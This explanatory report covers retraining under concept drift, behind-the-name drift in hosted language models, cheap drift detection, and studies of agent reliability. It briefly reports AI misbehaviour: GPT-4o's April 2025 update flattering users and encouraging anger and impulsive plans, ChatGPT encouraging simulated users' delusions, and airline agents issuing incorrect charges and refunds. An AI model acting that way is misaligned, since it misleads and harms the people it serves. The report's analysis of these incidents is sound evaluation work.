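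*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives a simple rule. Retrain when

probability of a real shift > cost of retraining / cost of keeping an outdated model

If retraining costs $2,000 and running an outdated model would cost $10,000, the restaurant should retrain once it thinks a shift is more than 20% likely. That probability and the cost of running an outdated model are hard to estimate.

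Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, compared strategies by their total cost:

total cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each period

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. They also tested a method that uses the records of earlier models to forecast how accurate the current model and a retrained one would be. On data about whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall, the average results were:

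| Strategy | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 1.0 | 3.34 | 1.0 | 2.54 |
| Retraining on an alarm | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Forecasting accuracy | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The alarm didn't account for the price of retraining, so it triggered too many retrainings when they were expensive and too few when they were cheap. Across a range of prices, forecasting had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, sometimes by a very small margin. But forecasting needs several earlier models to learn from, which a new product won't have.

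In Toronto, retraining when an alarm went off worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. Subasri and colleagues got the best results by using the previous 60 days of data, which allowed for delays in recording outcomes. Longer training made the model overfit and lose earlier learning. They simulated retraining on past records and didn't penalize it in their evaluation, so their result is compatible with Regol's. They also report that updating the model raised its AUROC during the pandemic by 0.44 compared with leaving it alone. This is hard to believe. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance.

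Recent data alone can also be too narrow. Vela and colleagues found that a weather model trained on three months of data had larger seasonal swings in its error than one trained on a full year. A longer history covers more seasons but includes more outdated examples.

Developers can instead leave the model alone and give it current information with each request, such as today's traffic or the latest medical guideline. This avoids retraining, but somebody has to keep the sources up to date, and every search adds time and computation. Guan and colleagues tested two off-the-shelf search systems on their guideline questions. With one, GPT-5's accuracy on current recommendations rose from 79.7% to 85.3%, but with the other it fell to 76.6%. GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by about one point with either system. Both systems helped more with questions about older guidelines, raising GPT-5's accuracy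 by 14 and 6 points. In one failure, the system found the right guideline, but the model still answered wrongly, probably because other search results contradicted the guideline.

These results cover two models from 2025, and newer ones may use search better. Search also helps only with changes that somebody has written down. If patients start responding differently to a drug, the hospital needs new outcome data before there is anything to look up.

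### Monitoring medical AI after release

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, advises makers of AI medical devices to prepare for such changes with a plan for monitoring performance after release. In August 2025 the agency issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans". According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, these plans let a manufacturer make certain updates without a new submission, as long as the device remains safe and effective. A manufacturer could use one to retrain a model more quickly when its performance drops.

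How to monitor devices is less settled. In its request for comment, which closed on 1 December 2025, the FDA noted that developers test many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked what should trigger a closer assessment and how companies respond to a decline in performance. The FDA (2026) followed in August with a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Neither document sets requirements, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

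The discussion paper raises the idea of accepting more uncertainty about a device before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That could bring useful devices to patients sooner, but it would rely heavily on monitoring in a field where the right answers often arrive late or not at all. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that monitoring may also need to cover the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which a device is built. That model often comes from another company and can change even if the device's manufacturer changes nothing else.

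## Why does an AI service change behaviour under the same name?

A company that builds a product on someone else's language model usually sends requests to it over the internet, using a name such as "gpt-4.1". The provider that runs the service controls how requests to that name are answered. If the provider changes something, the product may respond differently to the same requests, which is called behavioural drift. Unlike in concept drift, the right answers stay the same.

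### What can change behind a model's name

| Part of the service | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Weights (the model's parameters) | Further fine-tuning makes the model refuse more requests |
| System prompt (instructions the provider adds to every conversation) | A new line tells the model to keep its answers short |
| Numerical precision | The provider stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory |
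| Routing | Some requests go to a different model or type of server |
| Hardware | New chips round numbers differently |
| Serving software | New code chooses the next token in a slightly different way |
| Default settings | The model reasons for less time before it answers |

Some changes are unauthorised or accidental. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

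Some model names offer more stability than others. OpenAI can point "gpt-5-chat-latest" to a new version at any time, but "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" is a dated snapshot, and customers who request it expect the same model every time. Developers call requesting a dated snapshot "version pinning".

### Did GPT-4 lose an ability?

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 by asking whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect in March to nearly zero in June. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money. OpenAI denied this, but the result seemed to prove the users right.

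Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100% on such a test and one that always answers "composite" would score 0%, though neither can tell prime numbers from composite ones. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version still almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In one answer, the March version listed the possible divisors of 19,997 and said that none of them worked, without trying any.

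Chen, Zaharia and Zou's revised test included composite numbers, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The model may have lost an ability, but a change in its default answer could also produce both figures. Suppose half the numbers are prime and the other half are random composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67% of those composites are even or end in 5. A model that calls these composite and everything else prime gets all the primes and 67% of the composites right, or 84% overall. A model that calls every number composite gets 50%. GPT-4 may not have worked this way, but the possibility makes a score of 84% weak evidence that the March version could test for primes. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with small factors, so the last digit didn't help in their test.

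A model's capability is what it can do with a suitable prompt, while its behaviour is what it does with a particular prompt. Capabilities come mostly from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat often. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, and it can change behaviour a great deal while leaving capabilities largely intact.

A change in behaviour can be just as damaging for someone who depends on the service. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites another of the 2023 results, that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to add text around its code, and the 2023 study didn't check whether the code itself was correct. A programmer can delete the extra text in seconds, but an application that runs each reply automatically will fail.

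The two versions of GPT-4 were separate snapshots with different dates, so the dispute was about what an update had changed. It did not settle whether a single snapshot stays the same.

### Detecting a change from one token

Repeating a benchmark is an expensive way to watch for drift. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper test that uses the probabilities behind a model's first token:

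1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output. Some services also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
2. Collect N such replies, and N more at a later time.
3. Average each token's log probability within each group. If a token is missing from a reply's list, use the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher.
4. Compute the average distance between the two groups:

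S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₖ − bₖ|) / k

5. Shuffle all 2N replies into two random groups many times, and count how often the shuffled groups give an S at least as large as the real one. If this rarely happens, the service has probably changed.

Here a₁ and b₁ are the earlier and later averages for the first token, and k is the number of different tokens. If three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the first group and −0.6, −1.1 and −3.7 in the second, S is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.7)/3 = 0.3. The shuffling is needed because batch effects make the probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed.

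An arbitrary letter works because fine-tuning and most other changes to a model alter nearly all its parameters, including those that produce its reply to "x". To check this, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models and compared three tests. Here the AUROC measures how well each test tells altered models from unaltered ones:

| Test | AUROC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
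|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |

The top two are within the margin of error of each other on accuracy, but their costs differ enormously. The new test could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was much less sensitive to LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that changes the model far less at each step.

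The team then checked 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. (An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider.) They did not know when real changes had happened, so they set a strict threshold. They compared each day's replies with the previous day's and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

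Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, but that explains only part of the imbalance. The providers where those 34 changes occurred, together with two similar hosts that had none, averaged about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together averaged about 0.3. A hosting company can evidently change the precision, software or hardware it uses to run a model even when the model's weights are public. The test flagged no changes at OpenAI in 6.9 endpoint-years, but by the rule of three, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.4 per endpoint per year.

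The test can't show what changed or whether the answers got worse. One of the 37 cases looked like a superficial change in how the service labels tokens. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and the other two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for model changes that needs only the output text. The researchers developed it because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. The test sends random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer, which suggests that two possible next tokens are almost tied. Even a tiny change to the model can break such a tie. The method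 costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest test of its kind, and the researchers tried it on 131 endpoints.

### Does a dated version stay the same?

The largest reported change occurred under "gpt-5-chat-latest", a name that OpenAI can reassign to a different model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to a simulated user who drifts into conspiracy theories or delusions over 20 messages. The test was adapted from a benchmark called SpiralBench. The paper compared its own run from early October 2025 with SpiralBench's run from mid-August, on the 14 opening prompts that both had used. In August, harmful behaviour such as encouraging a delusion was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as pushing back, but in October helpful behaviour was far more common.

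Different people ran the two tests, but GPT-4o's results stayed about the same, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the reversal. The change was an improvement, but anyone relying on the August result would have had a badly outdated picture of the model. Behaviour also differed under the same name at the same time. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through OpenAI's interface for developers as in the ChatGPT app.

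The evidence that dated snapshots change is weaker. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 decide how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. Facchini sent the same 5,400 requests in September 2025 and again a year later. The advantage for founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the advantage for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to 0.

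Taken together, the differences between the two years were larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). A third run, five weeks after the second, showed an elite advantage of 0.38. But no single difference was statistically significant under the strictest test, and the 2025 records aren't enough to confirm which model was used.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a larger change. The study used the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as the evaluator and measured how strongly it shaped an agent's preferences. The measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The study concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model without announcing it. That is possible, but a fault in the experiment's own software could also produce eight exact zeros.

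Other parts of an AI service may change even if the model's weights stay fixed, and this can change how the service behaves. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) makes this point about a hosted model that began to refuse two questions about veterinary matters. The model had reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June, but did so in every run when the researchers later tried to recreate the June set-up. They advise recording the date of every test as well as the model's name.

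### Two failures that internal tests missed

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's answers worse, though nobody had meant to change the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for very long inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made the problem worse, and two days later it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour.
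- From 25 August, a faulty setting sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.
- New code for choosing tokens, released at about the same time, exposed a bug in a compiler. The software sometimes discarded the most likely token, depending on the batch size and other unrelated conditions. An earlier workaround had hidden this bug, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause.

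Anthropic gives no total number of affected users, but about 30% of those who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A small error rate can affect many users when each sends a lot of requests. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted at random, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice, follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

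Internal tests missed the faults partly because their results were noisy and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. If a model normally passes 80% of a 500-question test and 0.8% of requests begin to fail completely, its score drops by only 0.6 points, which is well within the test's 3.5-point margin of error. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

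OpenAI's failure in April 2025 came from a deliberate update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new version of GPT-4o reached ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April. It flattered them and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes seem to have weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

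OpenAI did not say in either of its two accounts how many people received the update, but it reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so the number was probably very large.

OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. That trial was poorly suited to finding the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

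### Later complaints about coding tools

A model can seem to get worse when people change how they use it, which may partly explain users' complaints that OpenAI's coding agent Codex was declining. OpenAI investigated for a week, and *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also connected more tools to Codex and were relying more on automatic summaries of long conversations, which lowered its performance.

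In spring 2026, complaints about Claude Code turned out to be justified. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product around the model:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to shorten waits | 4 March | 7 April |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an hour's idleness, which a bug repeated on every later turn | 26 March | 10 April |
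| System prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April |

Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's developer interface weren't affected. The second change passed code reviews and automated tests because it caused trouble only in sessions that had sat idle, and an unrelated experiment hid it from most of Anthropic's staff. The third passed weeks of internal testing, but when engineers later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop.

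Some drift builds up over several versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models mentioned goblins and similar creatures increasingly often, starting with GPT-5.1. The cause was a training reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality that unintentionally favoured metaphors about such creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced only 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Goblins were therefore nearly 80 times as common in its replies as in others, but further training had spread them to other personalities too.

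### How a better model can break an application

An update can raise a model's average score and still turn some right answers into wrong ones. Chishti and colleagues call these cases negative flips, a term they take from a 2024 paper by Echterhoff and others. Suppose a refund chatbot's old and new models each handle the same 100 requests:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
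| Old model right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but four requests that used to work now fail. The airline may find the update worse if it gave the chatbot only the 80 requests the old model handled correctly, shown in the first row, and sent the rest to clerks. The chatbot's accuracy on those 80 falls from 100% to 95%. The airline gets no benefit from the 14 new successes until it tests those requests again and changes its service to send them to the chatbot.

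Some answers flip by chance. Kaplan notes that in the 2023 study of GPT-4 and its predecessor, a single version gave different answers to about 3% to 7% of repeated questions. The airline should therefore also run the old model twice to see how many answers change without an update.

Chishti and colleagues looked for changes in behaviour in a small trial with 25 programming prompts and seven Claude models. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable, but the format of structured data often changed. Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of information, which could crash a program that expected the old layout. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change to the service, but with three to five runs per prompt, the difference could easily have been chance.

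### Pinning, testing and notice

Pinning a dated version protects a customer from planned updates to the weights as long as the provider keeps that version available. It doesn't protect against serving faults like Anthropic's. Of the four models Facchini tested in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name from the same service a year later. Google released gemini-3.7-flash in August 2026, and by 8 October Google was answering requests for that name with gemini-3.8-flash.

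Regression tests, which check that what used to work still does, can catch harmful changes whatever their cause. Chishti and colleagues recommend grouping the tests by risk and setting a separate pass mark for each group, so that an average can't hide a failure in one group. An airline's refund chatbot might have to produce valid data every time but reach the right decision in 95% of test cases. If a new version misses either mark, the airline keeps it out of use until someone has reviewed it.

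If the pass mark on a 100-case test is 95%, a model with a true success rate of exactly 95% will fail 38% of the time by chance. A model that has declined to 90% will still pass about 6% of the time. Running the old and new versions on the same cases, then counting how many change from pass to fail and from fail to pass, is more sensitive but requires access to the old version. When a provider changes a service without warning, customers can compare the new version only with results they have already saved.

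Advance notice gives customers time to run these tests. Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice, in documents they can edit at will. In both cases that could be checked, they failed to give the promised notice. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT. But providers can't announce faults they haven't found, and Anthropic took weeks to find its faults in 2025.

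Customers can fill part of this gap with an hourly one-token check, which costs almost nothing where the service supports it. An alarm from the check can trigger the more expensive regression tests. Facchini also wants every reply to carry a record of the version that produced it, so that a customer can trace a bad answer to an update. The record wouldn't reveal a routing fault unless it also covered the serving system.

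Companies that need more control can run an open-weight model on their own computers. Nobody else can then change the weights, software or settings, though they have to find and fix any serving faults themselves.

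## Do more capable models become more reliable?

A model's average score can rise while it still fails unexpectedly at easy tasks. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared models of different sizes from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on questions that ranged from easy to hard for people. Larger models trained to follow instructions got more answers right, but they still made mistakes on easy questions, so users needed to check answers at every level of difficulty. They also declined to answer much less often than earlier models, and frequently gave a plausible wrong answer instead.

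Suppose an older model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, declines 40 and gets 20 wrong, while a newer one answers 65 correctly, declines 5 and gets 30 wrong. Accuracy rises from 40% to 65%, and the share of attempted answers that are wrong stays at about a third. But someone who acts on every answer is misled 30 times instead of 20.

The models in that study are long out of date, and later evidence is mixed. In LLMLagBench, a 2025 test of what models know about recent events, smaller models declined to answer less often than larger ones. Newer models state their confidence more accurately, according to a much broader study of agents by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton.

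### How the Princeton study tested 15 models

The study covers OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models from early 2024 to mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest, such as wrong reference answers.

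| Dimension | What the team did | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times, at temperature zero where possible | Agreement between runs in outcome, actions and cost |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed names and data formats | Share of normal accuracy kept under the changed conditions |
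| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100 | How close the stated confidence came to the result |
| Safety | Had GPT-4o search the record of each task for broken rules | How often the agent broke rules, and how badly |

Predictability combines calibration and discrimination, and an agent can have one without the other. Calibration compares the agent's average confidence with its success rate. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, is how well its confidence ratings separate successes from failures. An agent that solves 80 of 100 tasks and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't show which 20 tasks it failed. Another agent that also solves 80, but states 60% confidence on each success and 50% on each failure, separates the two perfectly but is poorly calibrated.

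For the overall predictability score, the study uses a version of the Brier score:

predictability = 1 − average of (confidence − result)²

Here the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The first agent scores 0.84 and the second 0.82, so very different agents can have nearly equal scores.

### What improved and what didn't

Overall reliability rose only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks leave agents fewer ways to go wrong, whereas on the open web a small misunderstanding can lead an agent to an entirely different search.

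Outcome consistency remained low, ranging from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 agents on Princeton's public tracker. From run to run, agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem. Models that reason before they answer were generally more reliable than those that don't, although they weren't clearly more consistent on τ-bench.

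Most agents coped well when tools failed, and eight of the 15 got a perfect score on this test. They coped less well with reworded requests, where scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. A score of 0.84 means that an agent that normally solves 75% of tasks solves about 63% when the same requests are reworded. The agent with the highest overall reliability scored 0.84 on rewording, while the agent with the best rewording score solves only about half its tasks.

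Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination generally rose on τ-bench, though from a very low level, but stagnated or fell on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the tracker solves 80% of tasks, but its discrimination score is 0.54, which is barely better than guessing and tied for the lowest of the 15 agents.

The newest models also broke fewer rules. Their most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which an airline would notice.

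### Does the evidence support the conclusion?

Among the tracker's 15 agents, the more accurate ones are nearly always more reliable overall, with a correlation of 0.92. This seems to contradict the claim that reliability lags behind capability, but most of the correlation comes from one dimension, predictability. Accuracy has a correlation of 0.93 with predictability, 0.54 with consistency and 0.31 with robustness.

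Predictability can rise with accuracy even if an agent learns nothing about its own limits. An agent that states 90% confidence on every task scores 0.41 for predictability if it solves 28% of them and 0.83 if it solves 80%. Real agents with those success rates score 0.46 and 0.81. Some of the progress in calibration may therefore come only from accuracy rising to match confidence that was always high. That can't explain all of it, since Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

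If predictability is excluded, the gain in reliability is small. The least accurate agent on the tracker solves 17% of tasks and averages 0.82 for consistency and robustness. The agent with the highest overall reliability solves 75% and averages 0.88. This supports the study's conclusion, though some of the measures leave little room for progress. The least accurate agent already scores 0.92 out of 1 for robustness.

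Accuracy and reliability are also on different scales, so the slopes of their trends can't be compared directly. Between those same two agents, accuracy rises by 58 percentage points and the reliability score by only 0.18. But the gap to a perfect score shrinks by 70% for accuracy and 58% for reliability, and by that measure reliability seems to lag much less.

The result also depends on the choice to weight the measures equally. If only outcome consistency, discrimination and tolerance of rewording counted, the most accurate agent would score 0.76 and the least accurate 0.73. If only predictability counted, they would score 0.81 and 0.43. The least accurate agent scores well on outcome consistency because it nearly always fails.

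The team also corrected its consistency formula after publishing the preprint. The original formula gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that split three to two. The corrected scores for those two cases are 0.36 and 0.04. *New Paper*, the post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan that announced the preprint, reported outcome consistency from 30% to 75%. The corrected figures are higher, though the set of models has also changed. The team also stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers during the test, and the general trend remained after both corrections.

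Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. An agent that solves 80% of 26 tasks has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points if it gets the same result every time it repeats a task. The team tried only one set of supporting software per benchmark. Wrong answer keys also made agents that were confident and right look overconfident, so predictability improved for nearly every agent when the team dropped the 24 flawed airline tasks.

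Rabanser and colleagues answer some of these objections in the announcement. They fixed the list of measures before running the experiments, so they couldn't pick the ones that showed slow progress. They accept that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly, and that a straight line through their scores would reach 100% in about three years. But they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%, which would make a straight line far too optimistic. This is their judgment, and two years of data aren't enough to confirm or refute it.

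A perfectly accurate agent would be consistent, and it could truthfully claim full confidence every time. But Rabanser and colleagues argue that no current agent is close to perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as the old ones become easy.

The final version of the study added four models released after the preprint. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The study has no results for the GPT-6 or Claude 5 models. The research group Epoch AI tried some of those on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general capability index. This is evidence about the quality of the models'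 work and doesn't show how much they vary between runs.

### Success on longer tasks

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, mostly in software, and METR records how long the successful attempts take.
2. A model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
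4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually finishes them several times faster.

With task lengths on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The first was a record and the second was about the same as for older models, so this release extended what a model could sometimes do without extending what it could usually do.

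Those two figures give a b of about 0.58, which means the curve is shallow. On the same curve, the model would fail about one in 28 tasks that take a person one minute, and its 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. The seven-second estimate is unreliable because it extends the curve far beyond the data, but it shows how much a 50% horizon can leave out.

The 80% horizon has since grown as well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads it as about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus gives the model's 50% horizon as up to 16 hours. The 50% horizon was nearly 11 times the 80% horizon for Opus 4.5, and is about 4 times for Mythos Preview. This narrowing may not be real, because METR switched to a larger task set and corrected a calculation error around that time, and it calls measurements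 above 16 hours unreliable.

METR finds that time horizons grow at very similar rates at 50% and 80% success, and expects the same at higher success rates. If horizons double every four months and the 50% horizon is four times the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about eight months after the 50% horizon does. On this evidence, reliability improves with capability, after a delay. Marcus objects that a 50% threshold doesn't measure reliable performance and that nobody has measured the curves at 95% or 99%. METR says it has no 99% figure because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. By the 3/n rule, showing 99% reliability at a single task length would take about 300 runs without a failure, while METR's whole suite gives roughly 1,000 runs across all lengths.

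At its 50% horizon, a model may still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest, so much of its failure was repeatable.

Single measurements are very uncertain. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's time horizon estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR published a new set of harder tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports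 that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The choice of tasks matters as much for the 80% figures as for the 50% ones. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR's original tasks are scored automatically, involve no interaction with other people or agents, and mostly don't penalize mistakes. Naam compares such results with OpenAI's and Google's reports on their own staff's use of AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for vague requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Naam estimates from the models' general capability scores that METR's method would have given task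 lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Some of that difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark figures would be three or four times too long. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam's comparison depends on estimated horizons for models METR hadn't measured. Still, one would expect the benchmark figures to be too long, since they are based on tidy tasks and may not hold for messier work.

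### Do longer efforts make errors more random?

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) asks how errors change as models become more capable and work for longer. It runs models repeatedly on the same tasks and splits their errors into bias and variance. It then computes

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

In the courier example, the system that was always off by about 10 minutes has an incoherence of 1.6/101.6, or less than 2%. The system that was right on average but varied widely has an incoherence of 100%.

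Incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning and the number of actions it took. As models grew larger, incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed about the same or rose on hard ones. In a controlled experiment with small networks trained to imitate a step-by-step optimisation procedure, bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. This suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it consistently.

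This fits the Princeton finding that larger models often vary more from run to run. It would also mean that a model's failures on long tasks look more like accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That helps users in practice, because the study found that combining several attempts reduced incoherence. A larger reasoning budget helped only a little.

However, incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes more reliable. Suppose a model's squared bias falls from 60 to 10 and its variance from 40 to 20. Its total error falls from 100 to 30 and its answers vary less, but its incoherence rises from 40% to 67%. Anyone who wants to know whether a model has become more reliable needs its total error as well.

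The link between longer reasoning and inconsistent answers also has more than one possible explanation. Hard questions lead to both, so the length itself may do no harm. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question controls for difficulty, but a model may still reason for longer because it has already gone wrong. Larger reasoning budgets help slightly, which suggests that length alone isn't the cause.

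Variation in a model's answers also doesn't prove that it has no consistent aim. A chess program that picks its openings at random still plays to win every game. The study therefore gives stronger evidence about how predictable errors are than about what causes them.

### When is 90% good enough?

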